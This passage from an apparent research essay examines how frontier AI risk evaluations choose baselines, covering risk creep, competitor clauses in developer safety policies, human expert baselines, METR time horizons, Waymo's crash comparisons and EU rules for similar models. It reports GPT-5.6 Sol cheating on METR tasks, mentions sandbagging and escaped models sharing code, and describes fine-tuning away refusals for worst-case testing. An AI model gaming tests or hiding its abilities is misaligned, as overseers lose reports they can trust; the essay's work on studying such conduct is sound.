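| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry; its own researchers in 2024 for AI self-improvement | Fixed for these thresholds, moving for safeguards |
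| Anthropic, July 2026 | Best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons; progress without significant AI help for automated research | Fixed or hypothetical for these thresholds, moving for some release decisions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other publicly available models with weaker security | Moving, for protection against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | Moving |
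| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Moving |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Moving, perhaps without other AI models |

Meta's test sets the highest bar for showing that a model is dangerous. Its thresholds cover models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and in the definition Williams and colleagues quote, the catastrophe must be one that would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if attackers could use either of two equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because neither is necessary. The developer of the first model would have had to act, but the developer of an equally capable second model would not. If the first model were then withdrawn, the second would reach the threshold without having changed. Williams and colleagues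 note that Meta doesn't make clear how it applies the test in practice.

Google changed the wording of its framework during 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the February version allowed the company to adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September version, quoted by Williams and colleagues, compares against publicly available models with weaker security. It no longer requires that those models have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, though meeting that requirement may have meant only that nobody had traced any harm to them. Google also removed a line saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

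Amazon's wording leaves a different gap, because it doesn't specify which tools count. It refers to "existing tools, such as internet search", and Williams and colleagues think this might include other AI models. Depending on the reading, Amazon would compare a new model with a search engine or with the best chatbot on the market. In the invented trial, the uplift would be roughly 24 points over the search engine or 4 over the chatbot.

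### How small steps add up

Developers that compare each new model with the latest ones can let risk rise a lot without noticing. The Forum calls this risk creep. Suppose every developer allows each release to raise the risk by up to 10% from its level after the previous release. The chance of a certain kind of attack starts at 1% a year, and several companies make ten releases in total, each raising the risk by the full 10%.

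| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

If each release adds 10% to the risk, after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every company has obeyed the rule. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the starting risk would have ruled out the fifth release. Smaller increases only delay passing that limit. If each release adds 5%, the ninth one passes it, and if each adds 2%, the twenty-first does.

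These figures show what the rule permits, and actual risk could rise much more slowly. An attacker who already has one good model gains little from nine near-copies of it. Defences may improve between releases, and companies sometimes withdraw old models. But these are reasons to measure the total from time to time, which nobody does if every comparison is with the previous release.

Small steps are also very hard to detect, which is the strongest practical reason to keep using an old baseline. Evaluators needed about 2,300 attempts in each group to detect the earlier rise from 1% to 2%. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, they would need roughly 160,000. A developer that compares its model only with the previous one will therefore usually find no significant difference, and ten developers in a row can honestly report this while the rate rises from 1% to 2.6%. Detecting that accumulated rise takes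 only about 1,100 attempts in each group. That is still a large trial, but the same advantage applies on easier intermediate tasks.

A fixed limit doesn't settle which developer should hold back when the total risk reaches it. In the table, the first four releases add nearly all the risk the limit allows. The fifth developer could still go ahead if its safeguards cut its contribution from 10% to about 2.4%, but the sixth could then add no risk. It could fairly complain that it was being restricted because of risks other companies had created. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, share more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They need to prepare early, because a company acting alone at the limit can withhold only its own contribution.

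### Clauses about rivals with weaker safeguards

Some developers let a moving baseline affect their safeguards as well as their measurements, through the competitor provisions described earlier. These provisions spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", and the first frameworks from OpenAI and Google had no such provision. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. In February 2025, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that referred in some way to other companies' models or tools, and OpenAI followed in April. Williams and colleagues examine all six companies.

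Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why a rival's lack of safeguards could justify relaxing their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic argued that its own addition to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. To relax them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

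This is reasonable, since safeguards cost money that a company could spend on something more useful. But a company could keep its promise to stay ahead of the rival and still weaken its safeguards considerably. If the rival's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests, the company could let its own rate drop from 95% to 60%. The protection comes mainly from the judgement that overall risk will not rise, which Williams and colleagues break into three steps.

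The company must first establish that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold. This is hard even with the company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. With a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores from tests that differ from its own, or on marketing that exaggerates what the model can do.

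Next, it must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't infer all of them from a model's answers. Two companies may also achieve the same result with different techniques. A company can even be wrong about its own safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 133 million exchanges. Since a developer can miss a gap like that in its own systems, it should have only modest confidence in its judgments about a rival's.

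Mistakes in these two steps can compound. Competitive pressure encourages a company to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards, and both mistakes make relaxing its own safeguards look harmless.

The last step is to show that relaxing would leave the total risk about the same, so the company must decide how large an increase would be "meaningful". For misuse, whether the risk stays about the same depends on the three conditions described earlier: awareness of the rival's model, ease of switching to it, and no benefit from combining models. Williams and colleagues note that switching from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model, for example, may take computing power and technical skill.

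The earlier example of 20 attempts a year shows how much these conditions matter. Attackers succeed 1% of the time without help and 2% of the time with an unprotected model. If all of them can already use the rival's model, there are 0.4 successes a year, and relaxing a second company's safeguards adds nothing. If only half of them know about the rival's model and can run it, there are 0.3 successes a year (ten attempts at 2% and ten at 1%). When the second company then relaxes the safeguards on its better-known model, everyone can get help and the total rises to 0.4, so the company has added 0.1, as much as the rival did. If the better-informed half can also raise their success rate to 3% by using both models, the total becomes 0.5, and the second company has added twice as much as the rival.

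The reasoning fails even sooner for loss of control, because a second risky model can add nearly as much danger as the first, as with the two careless laboratories. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of their separate dangers.

Williams and colleagues also expect the clauses to affect how companies behave. If one company abandons its safeguards, others could immediately lower theirs, so the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone. Safeguards could also weaken gradually, through small relaxations that each look harmless. The company itself could face legal trouble, because a developer that recognised a risk, installed safeguards and later weakened them would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They think comparisons with rivals need much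 more analysis and public discussion before anyone treats them as standard practice, though they do not reject them altogether.

### How Anthropic's 2026 policy treats competitors

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and changed how it accounts for rivals. Version 2.2 made strict safeguards the default, but a rival's carelessness could justify an exception. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to meeting its recommendations for the whole industry only in certain circumstances.

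Two commitments can require Anthropic to delay development or release. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk. Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

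None of these commitments forces Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is the case that worries critics of competitor clauses. The two companies' policies also differ when nobody knows how safe the rivals are. OpenAI's clause then favours the stricter standard, because the company must keep its safeguards in place unless it can confirm what the rival has done. Anthropic must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It admits that it will often lack this information, and in those cases it can use its own judgement.

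Anthropic has added disclosure duties for cases where it concludes that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because others pose similar risks. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

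The company determined in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, so these provisions are more than hypothetical, although Zinner points out that it did not say which future models it had in mind. The policy also lets Anthropic pause when none of the commitments applies. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November it held back its newest model for six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to let safety measures keep pace with development. A company can evidently hold back for at least a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but it is less clear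 whether it could do so for a year.

Anthropic's risk reports assess both marginal and absolute risk, in words rather than numbers. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* defines marginal risk as what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible". It judged absolute risk to be the same, but defined it unusually, as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

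This hypothetical figure is useful because a company can't lower it by pointing to careless rivals. If Anthropic's protections were poor and everyone else's were equally poor, its marginal risk might look small, but this figure would be high. However, the figure can differ from the actual total risk. If Anthropic's models were well protected and a rival's were not, it would be low even though attackers had a dangerous model to use. Anyone planning defences would still need an estimate of the actual total. According to Constantin, Anthropic also downgraded the verdict in August, in the same report that disclosed the missing filters.

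### Why open-weight releases need an older comparison

In a University of California, Berkeley paper on intolerable risks, Raman and colleagues warn developers against using existing models as their only comparison, and they are particularly concerned about open-weight releases. If a company finds that its hosted chatbot is more dangerous than it thought, it can bring the risk back down by adding filters or withdrawing the model. But once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the company can't get them back, and users can remove many of the safeguards by training the model further.

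An open-weight release therefore stays in the moving baseline permanently. The next developer can point to it and say that its own model adds little risk, and the developer after that can point to both. Each may be right about its own model. But if the original release was a mistake, every later baseline includes the risk it added, and anyone who looks only at existing models will miss the mistake.

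Existing models still belong in the assessment, because a developer that ignored them would exaggerate the effect of publishing a model much like one that millions of people already have. But the developer also needs a pre-AI baseline to see whether the small increase in risk from its model starts from a safe level or from one that was already too high.

### Reporting against both baselines

Evaluators should report each result against a fixed baseline and a current one, and state which of them the decision is based on. They should choose both baselines before testing begins. For the fixed baseline, they record the month, the tools and the level of access, and keep these the same for every model. For the current baseline, they use the best alternatives an attacker could realistically obtain on the date of the test, including open-weight models, and test them under conditions comparable to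 those for the new model.

The fixed baseline should normally decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, leaving aside any safety margin. Otherwise the threshold rises with every release, and a model that would have required strong safeguards two years ago may require none today. The current baseline is more useful for decisions that depend on what attackers could use instead, such as how much to spend on preventing the theft of a model when an equally capable one is free to download. If a developer relaxes a safeguard because of the current baseline, it should also publish the fixed comparison to show how much total risk it is accepting.

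A fixed baseline can become unusable, for example because the old tools no longer exist. Statisticians who track prices face a similar problem when the goods in their basket go out of date, so they calculate the old and new series side by side for a while. Evaluators can likewise test at least one model against both the old baseline and its replacement. Without that overlap, changing the baseline date could remove years of accumulated risk from the record.

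In the invented trial, the developer would report that novices' success rose by 24 points compared with the tools of January 2021, and by 4 points compared with the best models available on the day of the test. It would add that its threshold is 20 points above the 2021 level, so it is applying the stronger safeguards.

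## Measuring how well people do without the model

After evaluators fix a baseline's date and tools, they still have to decide whose performance to measure. A first-year biology student and a professor of virology can get very different results with the same 2021 search engine. Evaluators then have to recruit enough of the people they chose, test them fairly, mark their work by the same standard as the model's, and report how much individuals differed.

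*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and refers readers to Wei et al. (2025) for guidance on running human baselines. The standard covers only reporting, but before testing anyone, evaluators must decide most of the baseline details that developers would report under it.

### Choosing and recruiting the people

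The choice of people to test depends on the threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. If a developer worries about beginners who use a chatbot to make up for missing training, the evaluators need beginners. If it worries about a government weapons programme, they need a team with time and equipment. If the model would take over a job, they should compare it with people who do that job now.

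Some of these groups are much easier to recruit than others. Evaluators can find suitable people for Anthropic's known-weapons threshold at any university. For the novel-weapons threshold, they can recruit from only a few hundred leading specialists, so even 20 participants would be a noticeable share of the pool.

Calling participants "experts" tells readers very little. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include the number of participants, their field, and their education or experience, because someone can hold a doctorate in biology and still know little about the skill being tested. They also cite Wei and colleagues on developers who announce that a model scores "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

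Reports should also describe how evaluators found the participants. A laboratory that tests its own staff gets people with the same teachers and habits, so its results may not hold elsewhere. Human baselines for AI tests also often include too few people, and evaluators should ideally calculate beforehand how many they need. In an example report that McCaslin and colleagues invented, 15 specialists average 62%, with an uncertainty of about ten points either way. A model that scored 68% might or might not be better than such specialists.

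### Time, tools, pay and marking

People need a fair chance to do well, just as models need good elicitation. The specialists in the invented example get eight hours. Their evaluators chose this limit after a pilot with three other people. The specialists can use the internet and basic scientific software but no AI assistants. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and afterwards 14 of the 15 rate their effort at eight out of ten or higher. If most had admitted to guessing to finish early, the evaluators would have learned little about what specialists can do.

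Training matters too, especially when the task is unfamiliar. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in planning AI experiments, paid each of its 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short review before starting. The experts then had the same time limits, computing limits and AI coding tool as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

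Whether people and the model should work under equal limits depends on what the evaluators want to measure. If they want to compare underlying ability, people and the model should get the same instructions and tools. If they want to know what an attacker could do without the model, eight hours is probably too short, since a real attacker could spend months. They should then give people more time, or at least say that the limit lowers the baseline.

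People and the model should answer the same questions, and the markers should not know whose answers they are reading. Evaluators often give people a shorter version of the test to save money. They can still make a fair comparison if they recalculate the model's score using only the questions people answered.

An average can hide large differences between individual scores. Suppose five specialists score 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, and another five score 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. Both groups average 40%, but a model that scores 50% outperforms everyone in the first group and only three of the five in the second.

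A carelessly run baseline will usually underestimate how well people do, because rushed or badly paid participants give up early. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can overstate a model's risk, which is true when the danger is that the model could match experts. But if a company wants to replace its technicians and argues that the model makes no more mistakes than they do, a careless baseline exaggerates the technicians' mistakes and makes the model look safer than it is.

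### Virologists on a troubleshooting test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts scored 21.1% and Beam scored 52%, which tied it with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third among the 13 models compared.

A related test of laboratory work with human pathogens gave a similar result. Experts scored 31%, and the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%.

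The virologists' score depends on how hard the questions are and on the exact-match marking, under which a partly correct answer could get no credit. In a laboratory, they could also ask a colleague, repeat the experiment or look at the equipment. The score therefore doesn't show that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories.

The experts answered only questions in their own fields, while each model answered the whole test. The experts' score therefore resembles that of a panel that passes each question to a suitable specialist and whose specialists don't confer. One virologist answering every question would probably have scored lower, and a panel that could confer might have scored higher. If the experts' questions were easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is also slightly biased, and recalculating the models' scores on those questions alone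 would correct this.

None of this is likely to close a 30-point gap. A developer can no longer use these tests to argue that its model lacks the troubleshooting knowledge of a typical specialist. In a bottleneck assessment, it would have to find another obstacle that still stops attackers, such as practical skill with equipment, and test that instead. The scores alone don't establish how much better a novice would do with a model's advice, because the novice would still have to describe the problem properly and carry out the advice.

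### METR's timed professionals

METR measures how long people take rather than how many questions they get right. It pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and labels each task with the time they needed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve reaches 50% is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the model takes.

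According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It started with about 460 attempts and kept 286, dropping failures, attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools, and attempts at tasks it didn't select.

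For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow run. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that leaving out the failures can make a task look easier for people than it is. Suppose five professionals attempt a task, two finish in four and nine hours, and three give up. The geometric mean is six hours, so METR would treat it as a six-hour task, even though most of the professionals couldn't do it. A model that succeeded half the time would be more reliable than the professionals, but the six-hour label wouldn't show this.

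The choice of professionals can also make people look too slow. They start each task without knowing the project, and an engineer who knows it might finish in a fraction of the time. METR therefore warns against assuming that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of an experienced employee's work. For some threat models, though, newcomers are the right comparison, because a hacker who breaks into an unfamiliar network also has to learn how it works.

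The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

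Measurements are much less reliable for long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, and METR considered estimates above that length unreliable with this set. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in early 2026, but the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Cost is one likely reason. At $100 an hour, paying three people to attempt a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, and a hundred such tasks would cost $1.2 million.

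How evaluators score cheating can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same software setup. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. METR had discarded people's attempts when they used banned tools, so applying the same rule to the model would mean discarding the runs in which it cheated, rather than counting them as successes or failures. Evaluators should choose one rule before testing starts and apply it to both people and models.

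Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

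Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark therefore doesn't show that a model can do a researcher's job for a week.

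### How the choice of person changes the verdict

Suppose a model scores 45% on a set of laboratory problems, and evaluators give the same problems to four kinds of people.

| People tested | Their score | What the model's 45% suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a search engine | 10% | It could give a beginner advice that the beginner would not find alone |
| Specialists, on average | 25% | Its written advice is better than a typical specialist's |
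| The best specialist on each problem | 50% | Some specialists still know things that it does not |
| A team of specialists with a week to work | 70% | It can't replace a well-organised team |

Comparing the model only with the team is irrelevant if the threat model is a lone novice, who has no team to consult. A developer could still use that comparison to say, truthfully, that the model remains far below human performance. Developers should therefore choose the comparison population before they see the model's score.

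Even the choice between an average expert and the best one can reverse a result. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempt each task and the best attempt becomes the baseline. If each expert solves 30% of the problems and their successes are independent, at least one of two succeeds 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). A model that solves 40% would then score above the average expert but below the best-of-two baseline. The best attempt is a sensible baseline for an organisation that can try several approaches and recognise which one worked. Evaluators who use it should state how many attempts people and the model each had.

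At the other extreme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This sample suits the paper's aim of comparing AI with the full range of human ability. It would be a poor baseline for a biological weapons threshold, since most adults have never worked in a laboratory. A model could far outscore them and still make mistakes that any technician would notice.

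Once models outscore individual experts, giving the same test to more experts will add little. McCaslin and colleagues accept this as a reason to leave out a human baseline, provided the developer explains why and offers another way to interpret the score. But people's results still give evaluators a fixed baseline.

Human baselines also remain useful on harder and more realistic work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A developer that looked only at the index could easily have expected those two to pass.

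Novices, meanwhile, remain necessary as the control group in uplift trials, however far ahead of the experts a model may be.

### Why people's error rate is not an allowance

A good human baseline can still lead to a bad decision if a developer treats people's failure rate as acceptable for a model. Suppose technicians complete 10,000 tasks a year and make one serious error in every 1,000, or about ten a year. A model makes half as many errors per task, but it is so cheap that the company uses it for 1,000,000 tasks a year, which results in about 500 serious errors.

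If people would have done all that work without the model, they would have made 1,000 errors, so the model halves the number. But if the company would otherwise have done only 10,000 tasks, the model adds 490 errors. Those may be worth accepting if the extra 990,000 tasks do enough good, but somebody has to weigh that benefit against the harm rather than rely on the lower error rate alone.

A company can set a limit on the model's error rate by first deciding how many serious errors it can accept in total. If it can accept ten a year and expects 1,000,000 tasks, the model may make one error in 100,000 tasks, which is 100 times lower than the technicians' rate. If the company expects to use the model more next year, the permitted rate has to fall further. The evaluation also needs to improve, because a test of 1,000 tasks would probably show no errors whether the true rate was one in 100,000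 or one in 2,000.

Errors can also happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each carry out a procedure once a day. If technicians make independent mistakes at a rate of one in 1,000, there will be about one failure a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly one in ten million. Suppose instead that all the laboratories use copies of one model, which works perfectly except under an unusual condition that affects every laboratory on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures happen 1,000 at a time. That would overwhelm an emergency service that could easily handle the technicians' mistakes.

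Shared blind spots also weaken checking. If a second technician independently misses one error in 1,000, an error has a one in a million chance of getting past both people. A second copy of the model may have the same blind spot as the first and miss nearly every error it makes. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, because people share textbooks and managers, and copies of a model can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often failures coincide, for example by giving many copies the same unusual case, rather than assume that they always or never do.

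### What driverless cars compare

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a detailed comparison of its cars with human drivers. The comparison relies on exposure data, meaning records of how far people and the driverless cars travelled as well as how often they crashed. The appeal to existing risk would imply that such careful measurement is hardly needed, because driving already causes a great deal of harm.

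Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is 841 fewer such crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less common. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

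To match human drivers with its own cars, Waymo used police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the places where it operates, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. A collision between two human drivers appears as one crash in police records but involves both drivers, so dividing crashes by miles would make people look safer than they are.

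Waymo also adjusted the human crash rate upward, because it must report every injury crash its cars are in, while about 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

The comparison has limits that Waymo acknowledges. The data don't allow adjusting for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cars have not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable for estimating how the cars change safety on today's roads, but an attentive, sober driver would be a harder standard. Waymo has used such a driver as a benchmark in other research, but it can't calculate a matching crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive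 while attentive and sober.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both Austin results could be correct because they cover different periods and kinds of crash.

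Since Waymo knows how many miles its cars drive, it can also estimate how extra driving would affect total injuries. It argues that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but a different test follows from its own crash rates. Each million miles that its cars take over from people prevents about 3.1 injury crashes, and each million extra miles adds 0.67. The gain would disappear only if the cars drove about 4.6 extra miles for every mile they took over.

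California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways anyway on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two recent incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction incident involved no injuries or collisions.

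The department's decision is compatible with Waymo's 82% figure. The company's comparison covers only surface streets, and it has too few freeway miles to make a separate comparison for freeways. The department was also responding to a specific failure that kept recurring after the company tried to fix it. Three cars in one closure could be an example of copies failing in the same way, although human drivers sometimes follow one another into the wrong lane too. A low average injury rate across five cities does little to protect a road worker behind the barriers from cars that don't recognise the closure.

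Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, the second time in 2026 that it had stopped them over safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

Developers of frontier models can match people and count exposure as carefully as Waymo does, but they can't wait for 271 million miles of experience before judging a danger such as a biological attack. Waymo itself uses separate tests and a written safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release. It then uses the crash data to check whether that decision was sound.

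## Comparing a new model with earlier models

With a relative capability assessment, described in the first section, a company can rely on its conclusion about an earlier model instead of evaluating each new model in full.

A company can rely on an earlier model's safety results for a new model only if it properly assessed the earlier model for the danger in question, the new model is no more capable in that area, and the new model has the same safeguards. A careful study of a model's biology capabilities doesn't justify skipping the hacking tests on its successor. If a chatbot is safe only because of its filters, its results don't carry over to an equally capable model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

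If the new model is somewhat better, the Frontier Model Forum says the need for further testing depends on how close the model may be to a capability threshold and how reliably test scores predict what it can do in practice. Suppose specialists expect a dangerous ability to show up as a score of about 80% on some test. If the old model scored 30% and the new one 35%, the developer can probably stop there, since even an error of 20 points would leave the new model well below 80%. If the scores were 70% and 75%, the same gain would call for deeper testing. The Forum adds that developers may decide in advance that a certain rise in scores, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems. They may also test borderline models in depth, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

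### The European Union's rule for similar models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, makes these conditions a formal rule. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. A later model also qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment, the company found the risk acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. In both cases the company must understand the model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. The Code presumes that companies understand their own models well enough.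 It presumes this for another company's model only if the company making the comparison has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including the parameters, so a rival's hosted chatbot would rarely qualify.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three checks:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
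2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on every relevant quick benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

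In return, the company does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. It still has to explain to the AI Office how the model meets the criteria, and most of its own testing duties remain. The exemption therefore mostly removes outside scrutiny. This makes a faulty comparison more harmful, because outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice it.

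### How unequal elicitation distorts a comparison

The comparison fails if evaluators bring out one model's abilities better than the other's. For example, a developer may have tested its old model two years ago with plain prompts and since built better tools, such as a search engine models can use and software that lets them check their own work.

| | Plain prompts | Today's tools |
|---|---|---|
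| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 43% | 58% |

The new model scores three points higher than the old one under either set of conditions. If the developer compares the new model's 58% with tools to the 40% in the old report, it will announce a gain of 18 points, 15 of which come from the tools. If it compares the new model's 43% with plain prompts to the old model's 55% with tools, the new model will look 12 points worse and pass. The second mistake is more dangerous, and a team short of time could easily make it by testing the new model on its default settings.

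The remedy is to run the old model again under today's conditions, which costs much less than repeating a study with people but requires the developer to have kept a working copy. Both models should get the same elicitation effort, though not always the same prompts, since a prompt written for one model may suit another badly. The tools may also help the new model more than the old one. If the new model scored 65% with them, its gain would be ten points rather than three, and the larger figure would matter for misuse because attackers can use tools too.

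Retesting the old model can also show that it is no longer acceptable. Suppose the developer had set its limit at 50% on this test. The old model originally passed with 40%, but its new score of 55% is over the limit, and so is the new model's score. A developer that looked only at the three-point gap would clear the new model by comparing it with one that now fails. The Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because people often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, if a reference model loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete any parts of the new model's assessment that it skipped.

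Chance also affects the gap between two such scores. On a test of 200 questions, the uncertainty in the gap is about ten points either way, so a new model that scores three points higher could really be anywhere from seven points worse to 13 points better. Finding "no significant difference" would therefore be little evidence that the models perform equally well. The developer should instead choose the largest gain it would accept, say five points, and show that the true gain is very probably smaller. If the measured gain is three points, the uncertainty must be at most two points either way. That requires about 4,700 questions per model if each answers a separate set, or about 950 in total if both answer the same questions and their results differ on only one in ten.

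### Refusals, leaked answers and worn-out tests

A model that refuses to answer can seem not to know the answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran into this problem when they tested gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the larger model scored zero because it refused. After further training, which included teaching it to comply, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. Without that training, gpt-oss would have seemed harmless compared with an older model that answered freely. Evaluators therefore need a version of each model that doesn't refuse, and they should check that neither model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

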